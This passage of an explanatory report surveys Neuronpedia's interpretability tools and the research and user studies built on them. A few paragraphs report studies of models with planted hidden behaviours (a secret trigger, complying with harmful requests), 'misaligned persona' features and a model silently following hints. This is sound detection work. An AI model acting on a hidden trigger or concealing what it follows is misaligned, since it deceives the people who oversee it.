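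Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs can confabulate, meaning that they sometimes write incorrect explanations. One possible reason is that training rewards a text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the vector, but doesn't check each statement. For example, the verbalizer might write that a passage is about a dog in a French village when the passage has no French village. If the reconstructor uses only the word "dog", the mistake doesn't lower the reward. Lin and Chanin asked readers to contribute reliable tests that would be hard to game, which suggests that good ones were still lacking in May.

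Lin and Chanin also tried the verbalizer on autoencoder features, giving it a feature's direction in place of an activation. Some of the explanations matched their features' top passages. They called the trial "super unscientific" and had no idea why it sometimes worked. If the method proves reliable, it would be cheaper than paying a frontier model for labels, and nobody would have to choose a prompt or examples.

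A feature's direction is an unusual input for a verbalizer, because a real activation combines many features. Francesco Zaffino, an outside contributor, later made the directions look more like ordinary activations, so the model's random quirks affected the explanations less. He also used one model's NLA to explain another model's features, after mapping one model's activations to the other's.

Neuronpedia now offers three ways of scoring ordinary labels with NLAs. *nla_reconstructor* turns the label into a vector and measures the cosine between that vector and the feature's direction. Its scores were almost always very bad, and Lin and Chanin suspect the idea itself is flawed. With *nla_verbalizer*, the verbalizer generates its own explanation of the feature, and the site measures how close that explanation is in meaning to the label. *nla_verbalizer_last* compares only the explanation's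 last paragraph with the label, because Anthropic's NLAs happen to write two paragraphs about the context and then one about the token. Lin and Chanin found this slightly better but "extremely hacky", and they gave no accuracy figures. Both verbalizer scores measure agreement between two automatic descriptions, so a correct label can get a low score when the verbalizer confabulates.

Smaller NLAs soon followed, including one that Andy Xu trained for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's team found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts, but couldn't get it to show more complex things, such as a model planning a line of poetry.

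### Finding attention heads

In June, Neuronpedia added HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads that Luger, Kamath and colleagues had built at Anthropic. At each token t, a head gives every token s up to that point a weight:

A(t,s) = exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(s′)/√d)

The query vector q(t) represents the kind of information relevant to the current token, and the key vector k(s) represents the kind of information token s contains. Both have d dimensions. The denominator sums over all the available tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The head then copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

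The dashboard for a head shows these weights on sample texts. It also lists the most frequent query and key tokens and measures how much the head attends to the current token itself. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) demonstrates the dashboard on an induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence it has seen before, using a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". When a visitor points at a part of the name, orange lines lead to the token that followed the same part last time, and grey lines show which later tokens attend to the selected one.

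Lin and Chanin found this head with the Head Finder, which ranks a model's heads by precomputed metrics. One of these, the induction score, is the average attention weight that a head puts on the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. If those weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 for three repeated tokens, the score is 0.8.

A high score shows where a head attends, but not what information it copies or whether later layers use that information. The metrics are computed on text from the Pile, so a head that matters mainly in chats may look unremarkable. Since July, visitors have been able to test heads on their own text.

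Neuronpedia also had to correct some of the first pages because the site had numbered the layers of Qwen 3.5 0.8B incorrectly. Lin and Chanin had counted 192 heads in the model, eight in each of its 24 layers, but only every fourth layer has full attention, which would leave 48 such heads. A head's web address contains its layer number, so links copied in June may now lead to a different head or to none.

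### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). The lens gives a ranked list of tokens. Neuronpedia launched its version on July 6 and supported 12 models by the end of that week.

The method improves on the logit lens of 2020, which multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the model's output matrix, as if no layers were left. Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens take the same shortcut with a feature's direction. The J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the vector:

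J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the vector after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table of how much a small change in each number of the first vector changes each number of the second. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. E is the average over pairs of tokens and over 1,000 prompts, because a single prompt would mostly show how the model uses a concept in that one context.

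The result is one matrix per layer, and the readout is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the output matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, J_ℓ h_ℓ equals h_ℓ and the formula becomes the logit lens.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" along the first axis, as h = (3, 0), while the output matrix's vector for "spider" lies along the second, as u = (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of u · h = 0. If the later layers rotate vectors by 90 degrees, J_ℓ h is (0, 3), and using it in place of h gives a score of 3.

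Fitting a lens takes a lot of computing because each prompt requires one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. Reading an activation with the fitted lens then takes a single multiplication by the lens's matrix. Neuronpedia offers fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. According to its Hugging Face download page, *Jacobian Lens*, Anthropic's library produced them.

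### How many legs does a spider have?

Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced the lens in *Welcome to the J-Space* by asking Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top entry in the lens is "spiders", although the question doesn't mention them. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

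Visitors can test this by swapping one concept for another. The software takes the lens directions for the two words, v₁ and v₂, and finds the amounts c₁ and c₂ that best account for the part of h lying along them. It then exchanges the two amounts:

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap removes 4 units of "spider", adds 4 of "ant" and leaves the rest of h the same. If the model now answers "six", the concept of the animal probably influenced the count. Lin and Chanin found that swaps easily oversteer small models, so visitors may have to apply them to fewer layers.

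Gurnee and colleagues ran many such tests on Claude. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped it with "Rugby," Claude named rugby. They also split Claude's representations of various concepts into a combination of up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it moved the new item into Claude's top five answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder.

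The paper concludes that models have something like a global workspace, the neuroscientific term for information that many parts of the brain can use at once. It takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. The lens accounts for only a small share of the variance, which is just as important for a visitor because most of what a model represents doesn't appear in the lens.

Some of these omissions are easy to predict. The lens lists only single tokens, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) try to close this gap in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and turn into next-token predictions in the last few. A readout alone also can't show that the model uses the concept, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*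 (2026) points out, so the spider example needs the swap.

### A favourable review and a failed replication

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper before it came out. The collected commentaries (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) include an essay by two neuroscientists on whether Claude has a conscious global workspace. Anthropic was still revising the paper while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

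In the most practical of the reviews, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) found the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling. His team reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to fit the lens.

Nanda also explains why averaged derivatives might work better than the tuned lens, an older method that trains a matrix to predict the model's final output. A model that is representing basketball will often go on to represent related concepts, and the tuned lens learns to predict those too. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much further processing, so it stays closer to what the vector currently contains. Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. For example, "basketball" is likely to appear soon after "Michael Jordan", though probably not as the next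 word.

He expects the lens to miss some concepts and list others that aren't there, and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Swaps can also mislead. In a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, replacing "France" might change the answer only because the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap. In Claude, swapping the country in the middle layers worked much better than swapping the capital, which is evidence against this explanation, but on some prompts in Qwen the two swaps worked about equally well. Someone who turns spiders into ants on Neuronpedia can test for this kind of overlap by also swapping "eight" and "six" at the same layers.

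A commenter on the review tested whether Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect hints that a model had silently followed. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-count method scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control texts the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter called chance, although the reported range of 0.532 to 0.659 doesn't include 0.5.

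The J-lens did much worse in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, in which a self-described beginner compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts. The comparison measured how high each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. On GPT-2 Small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. In early layers it typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, where the ranks were nearly equal (220 and 221). It also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which it should be good at.

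A simple programming error seems unlikely, because the code gave exactly the logit lens's results when the matrix was the identity. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 hardly helped. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each text improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but this was still far behind.

The choice of test and model explains at least part of this. A lens that shows "spiders" before the model answers "eight" is working as intended, but it would fail a test of predicting the next token. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and models that small may do little unspoken reasoning for a lens to find. But the J-lens also failed at predicting later tokens, which was a fairer test. A lens that works on Claude may not work on a small model.

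The replication also shows that a lens can score well without being informative. With only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries kept, the J-lens scored best at seven layers. But its top-ranked tokens for all 60 prompts came from a set of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

### What the J++ lens changed

An average over all tokens includes many that add mostly noise. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a small share of token pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's strength, and proposed using only those. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey took a different approach with the J++ lens, which Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced on October 15 along with an interface study by the MIT Media Lab.

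Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe how it works. The software sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar vectors and calculates a separate average Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the eight matrices with weights that can be negative:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

Suppose there are only two clusters of equal size. One matrix gives "spider" a score of 4 and "the" a score of 3, while the other gives them 0 and 3. The plain average ranks "the" first, by 3 to 2. Weights of 1 and −0.5 rank "spider" first, by 4 to 1.5, because subtracting half of the second matrix's scores cancels part of the noise in the first.

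The weights come from questions with a known intermediate step. For example, a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood should make "heart" appear in the lens. The J++ lens therefore needs labelled examples, which the J-lens doesn't, and may work less well on concepts unlike those in the questions.

The other change is to the backward pass that calculates the derivatives. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* had already tried this change on its own. Errors build up as the calculation goes back through the layers, so the R-lens treats certain quantities, such as the normalisation factors, as constants. It also corrects the double counting when an MLP multiplies two numbers. If a = 2 and b = 3, ordinary derivatives assign the whole product of 6 to each number, or 12 in total. The R-lens assigns half to each, so the total is 6.

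In a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, and the J-lens only at layer 14. The improvement over the J-lens was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the biggest model in the comparison, and absent in the smallest models. This improvement shows that at least some of the noise in the early layers came from the J-lens and not from the model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J++ lens on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with hidden behaviours, such as bringing up whales after a secret trigger. When they used it to read the differences between the altered and original weights, it ranked the words that revealed the behaviour higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings. Results were mixed for activations, which Neuronpedia's visitors look at. The first whale word rose from 22nd to second, but for a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests, the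 first refusal word fell from 18,492nd to 23,906th.

### Neurons again

On November 9, Neuronpedia released 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Neurons had also been the subject of its first game. The release averages about 960,000 neurons per model, three times as many as GPT-2 XL has.

The release came with 1.3 million "community" labels. It is uncertain who wrote them, but volunteers can't have written more than a small part by hand, since players of the labelling game produced only a little over 10,000. Most could come from earlier automatic projects. Transluce's descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting both directions of each neuron, and OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL total about 1.2 million, although the match may be a coincidence. Even if every label belongs to a different neuron, about 85 percent of the neurons have none.

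Neuronpedia's reasons for returning to neurons are also unclear. One practical advantage is that neurons come with the model, so nobody has to train an autoencoder, and two groups studying the same model will always have the same neurons. Labels also cost much less than they did during the game. Many neurons are polysemantic, though, which remains a difficulty.

ICA Lens, which arrived with the neurons, also avoids training a large autoencoder. It uses independent component analysis, a much older statistical method, to look for directions that are active selectively. Along a random direction, many small influences add up, and the values tend to follow a bell curve. A direction that responds only to one topic is near zero most of the time and occasionally very high. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis:

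K = E[(x − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3

Here μ is the average of the values x, and σ is their standard deviation. K is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for a direction with a value of 1 on one token in 100 and 0 on the rest.

The ICA Lens website, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, reports that the directions ICA finds correspond to recurring words, topics and contexts, and that the same word breaks down into different components in different contexts. The main limit is the number of directions. ICA Lens' *Future projects* explains that standard ICA finds at most one direction per activation dimension. That is 768 per layer for GPT-2 Small's residual stream, while autoencoders for the same layer often have tens of thousands of features. If superposition is common, ICA Lens must miss many features. Fitting it on several kinds of text and comparing the results might recover some.

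### interp-engine

Since August, all these live tools have run on interp-engine, Neuronpedia's server software. It builds on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. According to Lin, standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. That is enough for a J-lens, but other experiments require reading or changing attention patterns or the inside of an MLP. Interp-engine offers 34 standard access points, with the same names in every model from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. It also handles models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash that have several residual streams in parallel.

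In Lin's demonstration, a J-lens run on that model finished about seven times faster than with the Transformers library. The 40-fold gain mentioned earlier is larger, probably because it measures the server's total throughput. Lin has published his full benchmark results.

When interpretability software returns the wrong activations, the error is hard to notice. If a program reads a vector just before a normalisation step instead of just after it, the numbers still look plausible, and an autoencoder will still turn them into labelled features. Lin therefore compared interp-engine's output with that of Transformers and other interpretability software on more than 50 models. He found several incorrect outputs in the other programs and helped to fix them. He doesn't name the programs or describe the errors in his announcement, so researchers who used them can't tell from it whether their own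 results were affected. The scripts are public, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

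## What non-specialists and independent researchers did with the platforms

Neuronpedia announced its open-source release in March 2025, promising interpretability tools "for absolutely everyone, for free". It is hard to tell who then used them. Most outsiders who have published work based on the site already had technical training, and the main controlled study of ordinary users tested a different kind of display.

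### Counting the users

In June 2025, Lin reported a record of 100,000 API calls in one day, or slightly more than one per second. This figure is a poor guide to the number of people using the API, because a single program can make thousands of calls. An account with the default limit of 240 steering requests an hour could make 5,760 a day, so about 17 such accounts could have set the record, or fewer if some had a higher limit.

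Neuronpedia doesn't appear to have published a daily average, a number of active users or any information about their occupations. Its counts of attribution graphs don't measure how many people made them, since someone who tries ten versions of a prompt makes ten graphs. All these figures come from the site itself.

Code contributions are easier to check because they are public. In the same newsletter, Lin thanked three programmers, whose work included a function that splits text into tokens and some initial tests for the inference server. One of them seems to have co-authored SAELens, so not all were newcomers to the project.

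Citations of Neuronpedia come from outside the site, but they cover very different uses. Some papers take its data, some borrow ideas for an interface, and others only mention it as related work. A citation count wouldn't distinguish between these uses, and Neuronpedia doesn't seem to publish one.

### Grouping graph nodes automatically

Giuseppe Birardi, chief technology officer of the company Orma Lab, developed one of the more substantial independent projects, a program that automates much of the work of interpreting attribution graphs. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), he estimates that even an experienced user can take about two hours to interpret the graph for one prompt.

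The program selects the features with the most influence on the answer. It then tests them on new texts that target particular concepts in varied contexts, and groups the features that respond similarly. In the Dallas graph, for example, a feature that is active on "Texas" in several sentences, but not on "California", would belong in a Texas group. Testing features on new text should make the groups less dependent on the stored labels.

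Neuronpedia's scores for the resulting subgraphs averaged about 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness across two graphs about capitals. Most of the direct input to the important nodes therefore came from other nodes in the subgraph, but only about half of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. The method could do better or worse on other subjects.

Neither score tests the grouping itself, because both depend only on which nodes are in the subgraph. Moving a node from the Texas group to the "capital" group would leave both unchanged. Birardi's other results are more relevant to the grouping. His groups were easier to interpret than groups based on the features' geometry. When he swapped the place named in the prompt, early-layer features tended to carry over to the new prompt, while late features that promote a particular word were more specialised. Patel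 and colleagues tested their own automatic method more rigorously by comparing its groups with human-made ones.

Birardi went on to work with Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI. Their paper *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, listed by the machine learning conference ICML, points out that existing methods often label features without testing the effect of changing those features.

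### Patterns in 99 graphs

Michael J. Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a method from systems biology to attribution graphs. His tool, circuit-motifs, searches the graphs for motifs, which are small wiring patterns that recur throughout a network. Kenney ran it on 99 graphs from Neuronpedia. Birardi estimated that interpreting that many by hand would take about 200 hours. Lin and colleagues presented the tool in April 2026.

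The graphs consisted largely of feedforward loops, in which node A acts on B, B acts on C, and A also acts on C directly. In one circuit that Kenney traced, these loops formed a chain. The first stage processed the words of the prompt, the next identified what they referred to, and in the last stage possible answers suppressed one another. The mix of motifs was similar across all task types, although the strength of individual motifs varied.

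Part of this result follows from the way the graphs are built. Edges run only forward through the model, so the nodes can't form a circle. If three nodes are all connected to one another, the only pattern they can form is a feedforward loop. In a random graph with n nodes, where each pair is connected with probability p, the expected number of these loops is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 × p³

A random graph with 50 nodes and a 0.2 probability of each edge would have about 157 loops (19,600 × 0.008), even though it has no meaningful structure. The number of loops in a real graph is therefore informative only when compared with random graphs that also run forward. Kenney had expected the loops and took them as confirmation that his tool worked. The chain of stages is a more interesting finding, but it needs steering tests and more examples.

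### Hosted features as research data

Other researchers have used Neuronpedia's features and labels as data. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that maps the features related to a chosen list of concepts. One list had 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and another had 1,683 concepts from academic subjects. For each concept, the tool uses Neuronpedia's API to find features with similar labels and by default keeps those with a similarity above 0.5.

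The search covered about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, or 1.7 million in total. At EleutherAI's estimate of 13 cents per feature for the older labelling methods, creating the labels would have cost about $220,000.

On the resulting maps, features for food and electronic devices were mixed in the early layers and more clearly separated in the deeper ones. But the labels determined which features appeared on each map, so differences between layers could be partly due to the labelling. A query for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News, which a program could easily count as animal features. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of their results depends heavily on the quality of the labels.

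Bhalla and colleagues, whose paper passed peer review for ICLR 2026, used Neuronpedia in a way that doesn't depend on labels. Besides quoting a hosted feature as an example, they chose models, layers and settings for their own autoencoders that would make them comparable with those on the site. For instance, they trained an autoencoder with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Matching these choices makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the training method they were testing.

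Neuronpedia became involved in Arditi and Chen's work on "misaligned persona" features only after the research was done. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) presents features that become more active in such models. Neuronpedia describes the project as a reproduction of earlier work, but Arditi and Chen started it before they learned of OpenAI's similar study, and stopped after they learned of it. Similar results from two groups working separately are better evidence than a replication by people who already know the result, although Arditi and Chen published only initial results.

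They did this work in May 2025 as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so they weren't independent in the way Birardi and Kenney were. By September 12, Decode had put their autoencoders on Neuronpedia. Visitors could inspect seven layers each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and later use the features to steer the Llama model.

Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare shows two Neuronpedia features side by side. Lin and colleagues demonstrated it with features from the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B. Users choose the features, so they have to work out whether the two are counterparts or just have similar top-activating passages.

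### Courses, videos and the press

Teaching is less well documented than research. According to Neuronpedia, the joint review of August 2025 came with a tutorial called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", and Lin announced a fellowship opportunity in that month's newsletter. No course appears to have published how many of its students used the site or whether the site helped them learn.

Zach Goldfine built a system for replicating papers on different models while he was studying interpretability through the ARENA 3.0 curriculum. The system doesn't rely on Neuronpedia's servers. Users can ask a coding agent, such as Claude Code, to replicate a paper on a MacBook and submit the results. Goldfine used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, with six open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues were enthusiastic, but they wanted the system's results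 compared with replications done by hand.

The technology podcast Latent Space included a demonstration of Neuronpedia's attribution graphs in a long video about Anthropic's method. Neuronpedia's home page displays the names of *MIT Technology Review* and VentureBeat beside those of several laboratories. Such coverage may have brought in curious visitors, but there are no public figures for how many came or what they did.

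### Can visitors read a dashboard correctly?

No published study seems to have tested whether lay visitors interpret Neuronpedia's dashboards correctly. A suitable test would show people a dashboard, ask them which new sentences should activate the feature, and compare their answers with the model's activations. The 2023 labelling game was similar, but it used a simulator to score players' labels.

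A small study of experts suggests that feature pages are hard to read even with training. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested a similar tool, SAEfarer, with five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability. Like Neuronpedia, SAEfarer shows text that activates a feature and has a box for trying other text. After a tutorial and some practice, the students spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into four subjects.

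The students liked the tool but often found that the short excerpts gave too little context. A feature's activation can depend on words outside the excerpt, so someone who copies the excerpt into the test box may get a different result and wrongly blame the label. Some features also had no clear meaning, and one student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues agreed that they could have trained better autoencoders. The study had only five participants, so it can't show how common these problems are, and it didn't measure how often the students interpreted a feature correctly.

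### The Drift Calibrator

Neuronpedia announced the Drift Calibrator, an interface project with the MIT Media Lab, in October 2026. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) appear to describe the study behind it in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They tested whether people judge a chatbot's behaviour better when they can see readings from inside the model. The chatbot was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the readings covered six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

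To find a direction for each trait, the researchers had the model answer 40 questions under five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be empathetic or unempathetic. After discarding answers that didn't express the intended trait, they subtracted the average activations for one side from those for the other. The trait's score in a conversation is

s = a · v / ‖v‖²

Here v is the trait's direction and a is the activation at the last token of the user's message. If v = (2, 0) and a = (1, 3), the score is 2/4, or 0.5, because a extends half the length of v in that direction. The software then rescales the scores so that traits can be compared. The display can change before the model has written its reply.

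The 246 participants, recruited online in the United States, each had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a role-playing character. Nobody saw any readings during the first. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to no display, a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, or a live chart that changed with every message and pointed out large shifts. Participants rated the six traits before and after each conversation. Their error was

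error = √[Σ(rating − score)² / 6]

Ratings were rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and errors are on the same scale. In the first session, people's ratings were further from the scores after the conversation than before it. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character.

In the second session, participants with either chart had smaller errors than those without one. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations on the main measure, which used each trait's average score over the conversation. If errors follow a bell curve, a random participant with a chart would do better than one without a chart about 60 percent of the time. Participants with the live chart did better than those with the fixed one by a similar amount (0.32) on the main measure, but the difference was not significant when the researchers used the first or last score.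 The charts helped most with the role-playing character.

The scores shown to participants also served as the correct answers, which weakens this result. Karny and colleagues argue that participants couldn't just copy the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation. But the live chart kept a history of every trait, so anyone who trusted it would probably give answers closer to the scores, whether or not the scores accurately described the chatbot's behaviour.

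One participant asked the chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant ignored the chart, found the replies "very kind and empathetic" and gave the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's empathy score averaged −0.38, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. They acknowledge that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. The study doesn't establish whether the participant missed something or the score was wrong.

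The empathy score may also depend on the subject of the conversation. For another participant, it fell from slightly positive to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings and stayed low for the next nine turns. A plain answer about savings doesn't need much empathy, so a low score may not mean the model's attitude to the user has changed.

The researchers also checked the scores by writing instructions for different levels of each trait, and the scores followed the intended levels closely. They then simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. With the assistant, these messages raised the empathy score by 0.66 but the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The display may therefore be much less useful for showing people whether a chatbot is flattering them.

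In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed people a chart of the chatbots they were designing. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The chart increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. In a later study by the same researchers, trust rose only among participants without a chart. Those participants also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, while the others did not. The researchers suggest that the charts reduced overconfidence, though they don't report a direct test of whether the change in confidence differed between the groups. The two studies therefore leave it unclear how such displays affect trust.

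Neither study shows that ordinary people can use Neuronpedia's other pages. The researchers chose a few traits with familiar names, tested the readings and taught participants how to read the chart. A visitor to a feature dashboard has to choose among millions of features, often with only a machine-written label to start from.

### Did hosting lower the barrier?

Most of this research would have been possible without a hosted site. Birardi and Kenney could have made their graphs in a notebook with Anthropic's released library and a suitable GPU, but they would have had to set up the software themselves, and their readers would not have had an easy way to open the same graphs. Yan and colleagues probably saved the most work, because they didn't have to label 1.7 million features, though after March 2025 they could have searched a downloaded copy of the labels instead.

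Other projects relied on the site even less. The MIT researchers ran their own copy of Llama, and Arditi and Chen had finished their research before Neuronpedia hosted the results. The self-described beginner who failed to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 used an ordinary processor and separate code.

Hosting matters most to people who can't program, since they have little use for a notebook, but they are also the group we know least about. All the independent researchers described here could write software or had a coding agent that could. Karny and colleagues describe Neuronpedia as a platform for researchers and others with a technical background, and the site's vocabulary supports that description.

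Coding agents may reduce the advantage of ready-made tools. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that building an interpretability tool or starting a research project often took only a few dollars and "a well-crafted prompt". They saw a greater need for help finding and organising the results, and launched Interpretability Explorer, a public directory of tools, papers and replications. If they are right, Neuronpedia may become more useful as a shared reference and less necessary as a place to run experiments.

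Hosted platforms don't give users access to the internals of closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, and request limits and GPU costs still restrict large experiments. Lack of knowledge may be the hardest barrier to remove, because a website that runs tests for visitors can't make sure they choose good ones.

Easy browsing also makes convincing coincidences easier to find. If a visitor tests 20 false ideas, and each has a 5 percent chance of producing a persuasive example, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Notebook users face the same problem, but on the site each attempt takes only seconds. Visitors who post a persuasive example may not mention the failed attempts.

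Neuronpedia sometimes warns users about weak evidence. For example, it launched OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer with a note that the work wasn't fully validated and that researchers should be cautious. Nobody seems to have measured how often claims based on the site are wrong. This would be fairly easy to study because the site has permanent links. Researchers could collect 100 papers and forum posts that cite a dashboard and test each claim on new text.
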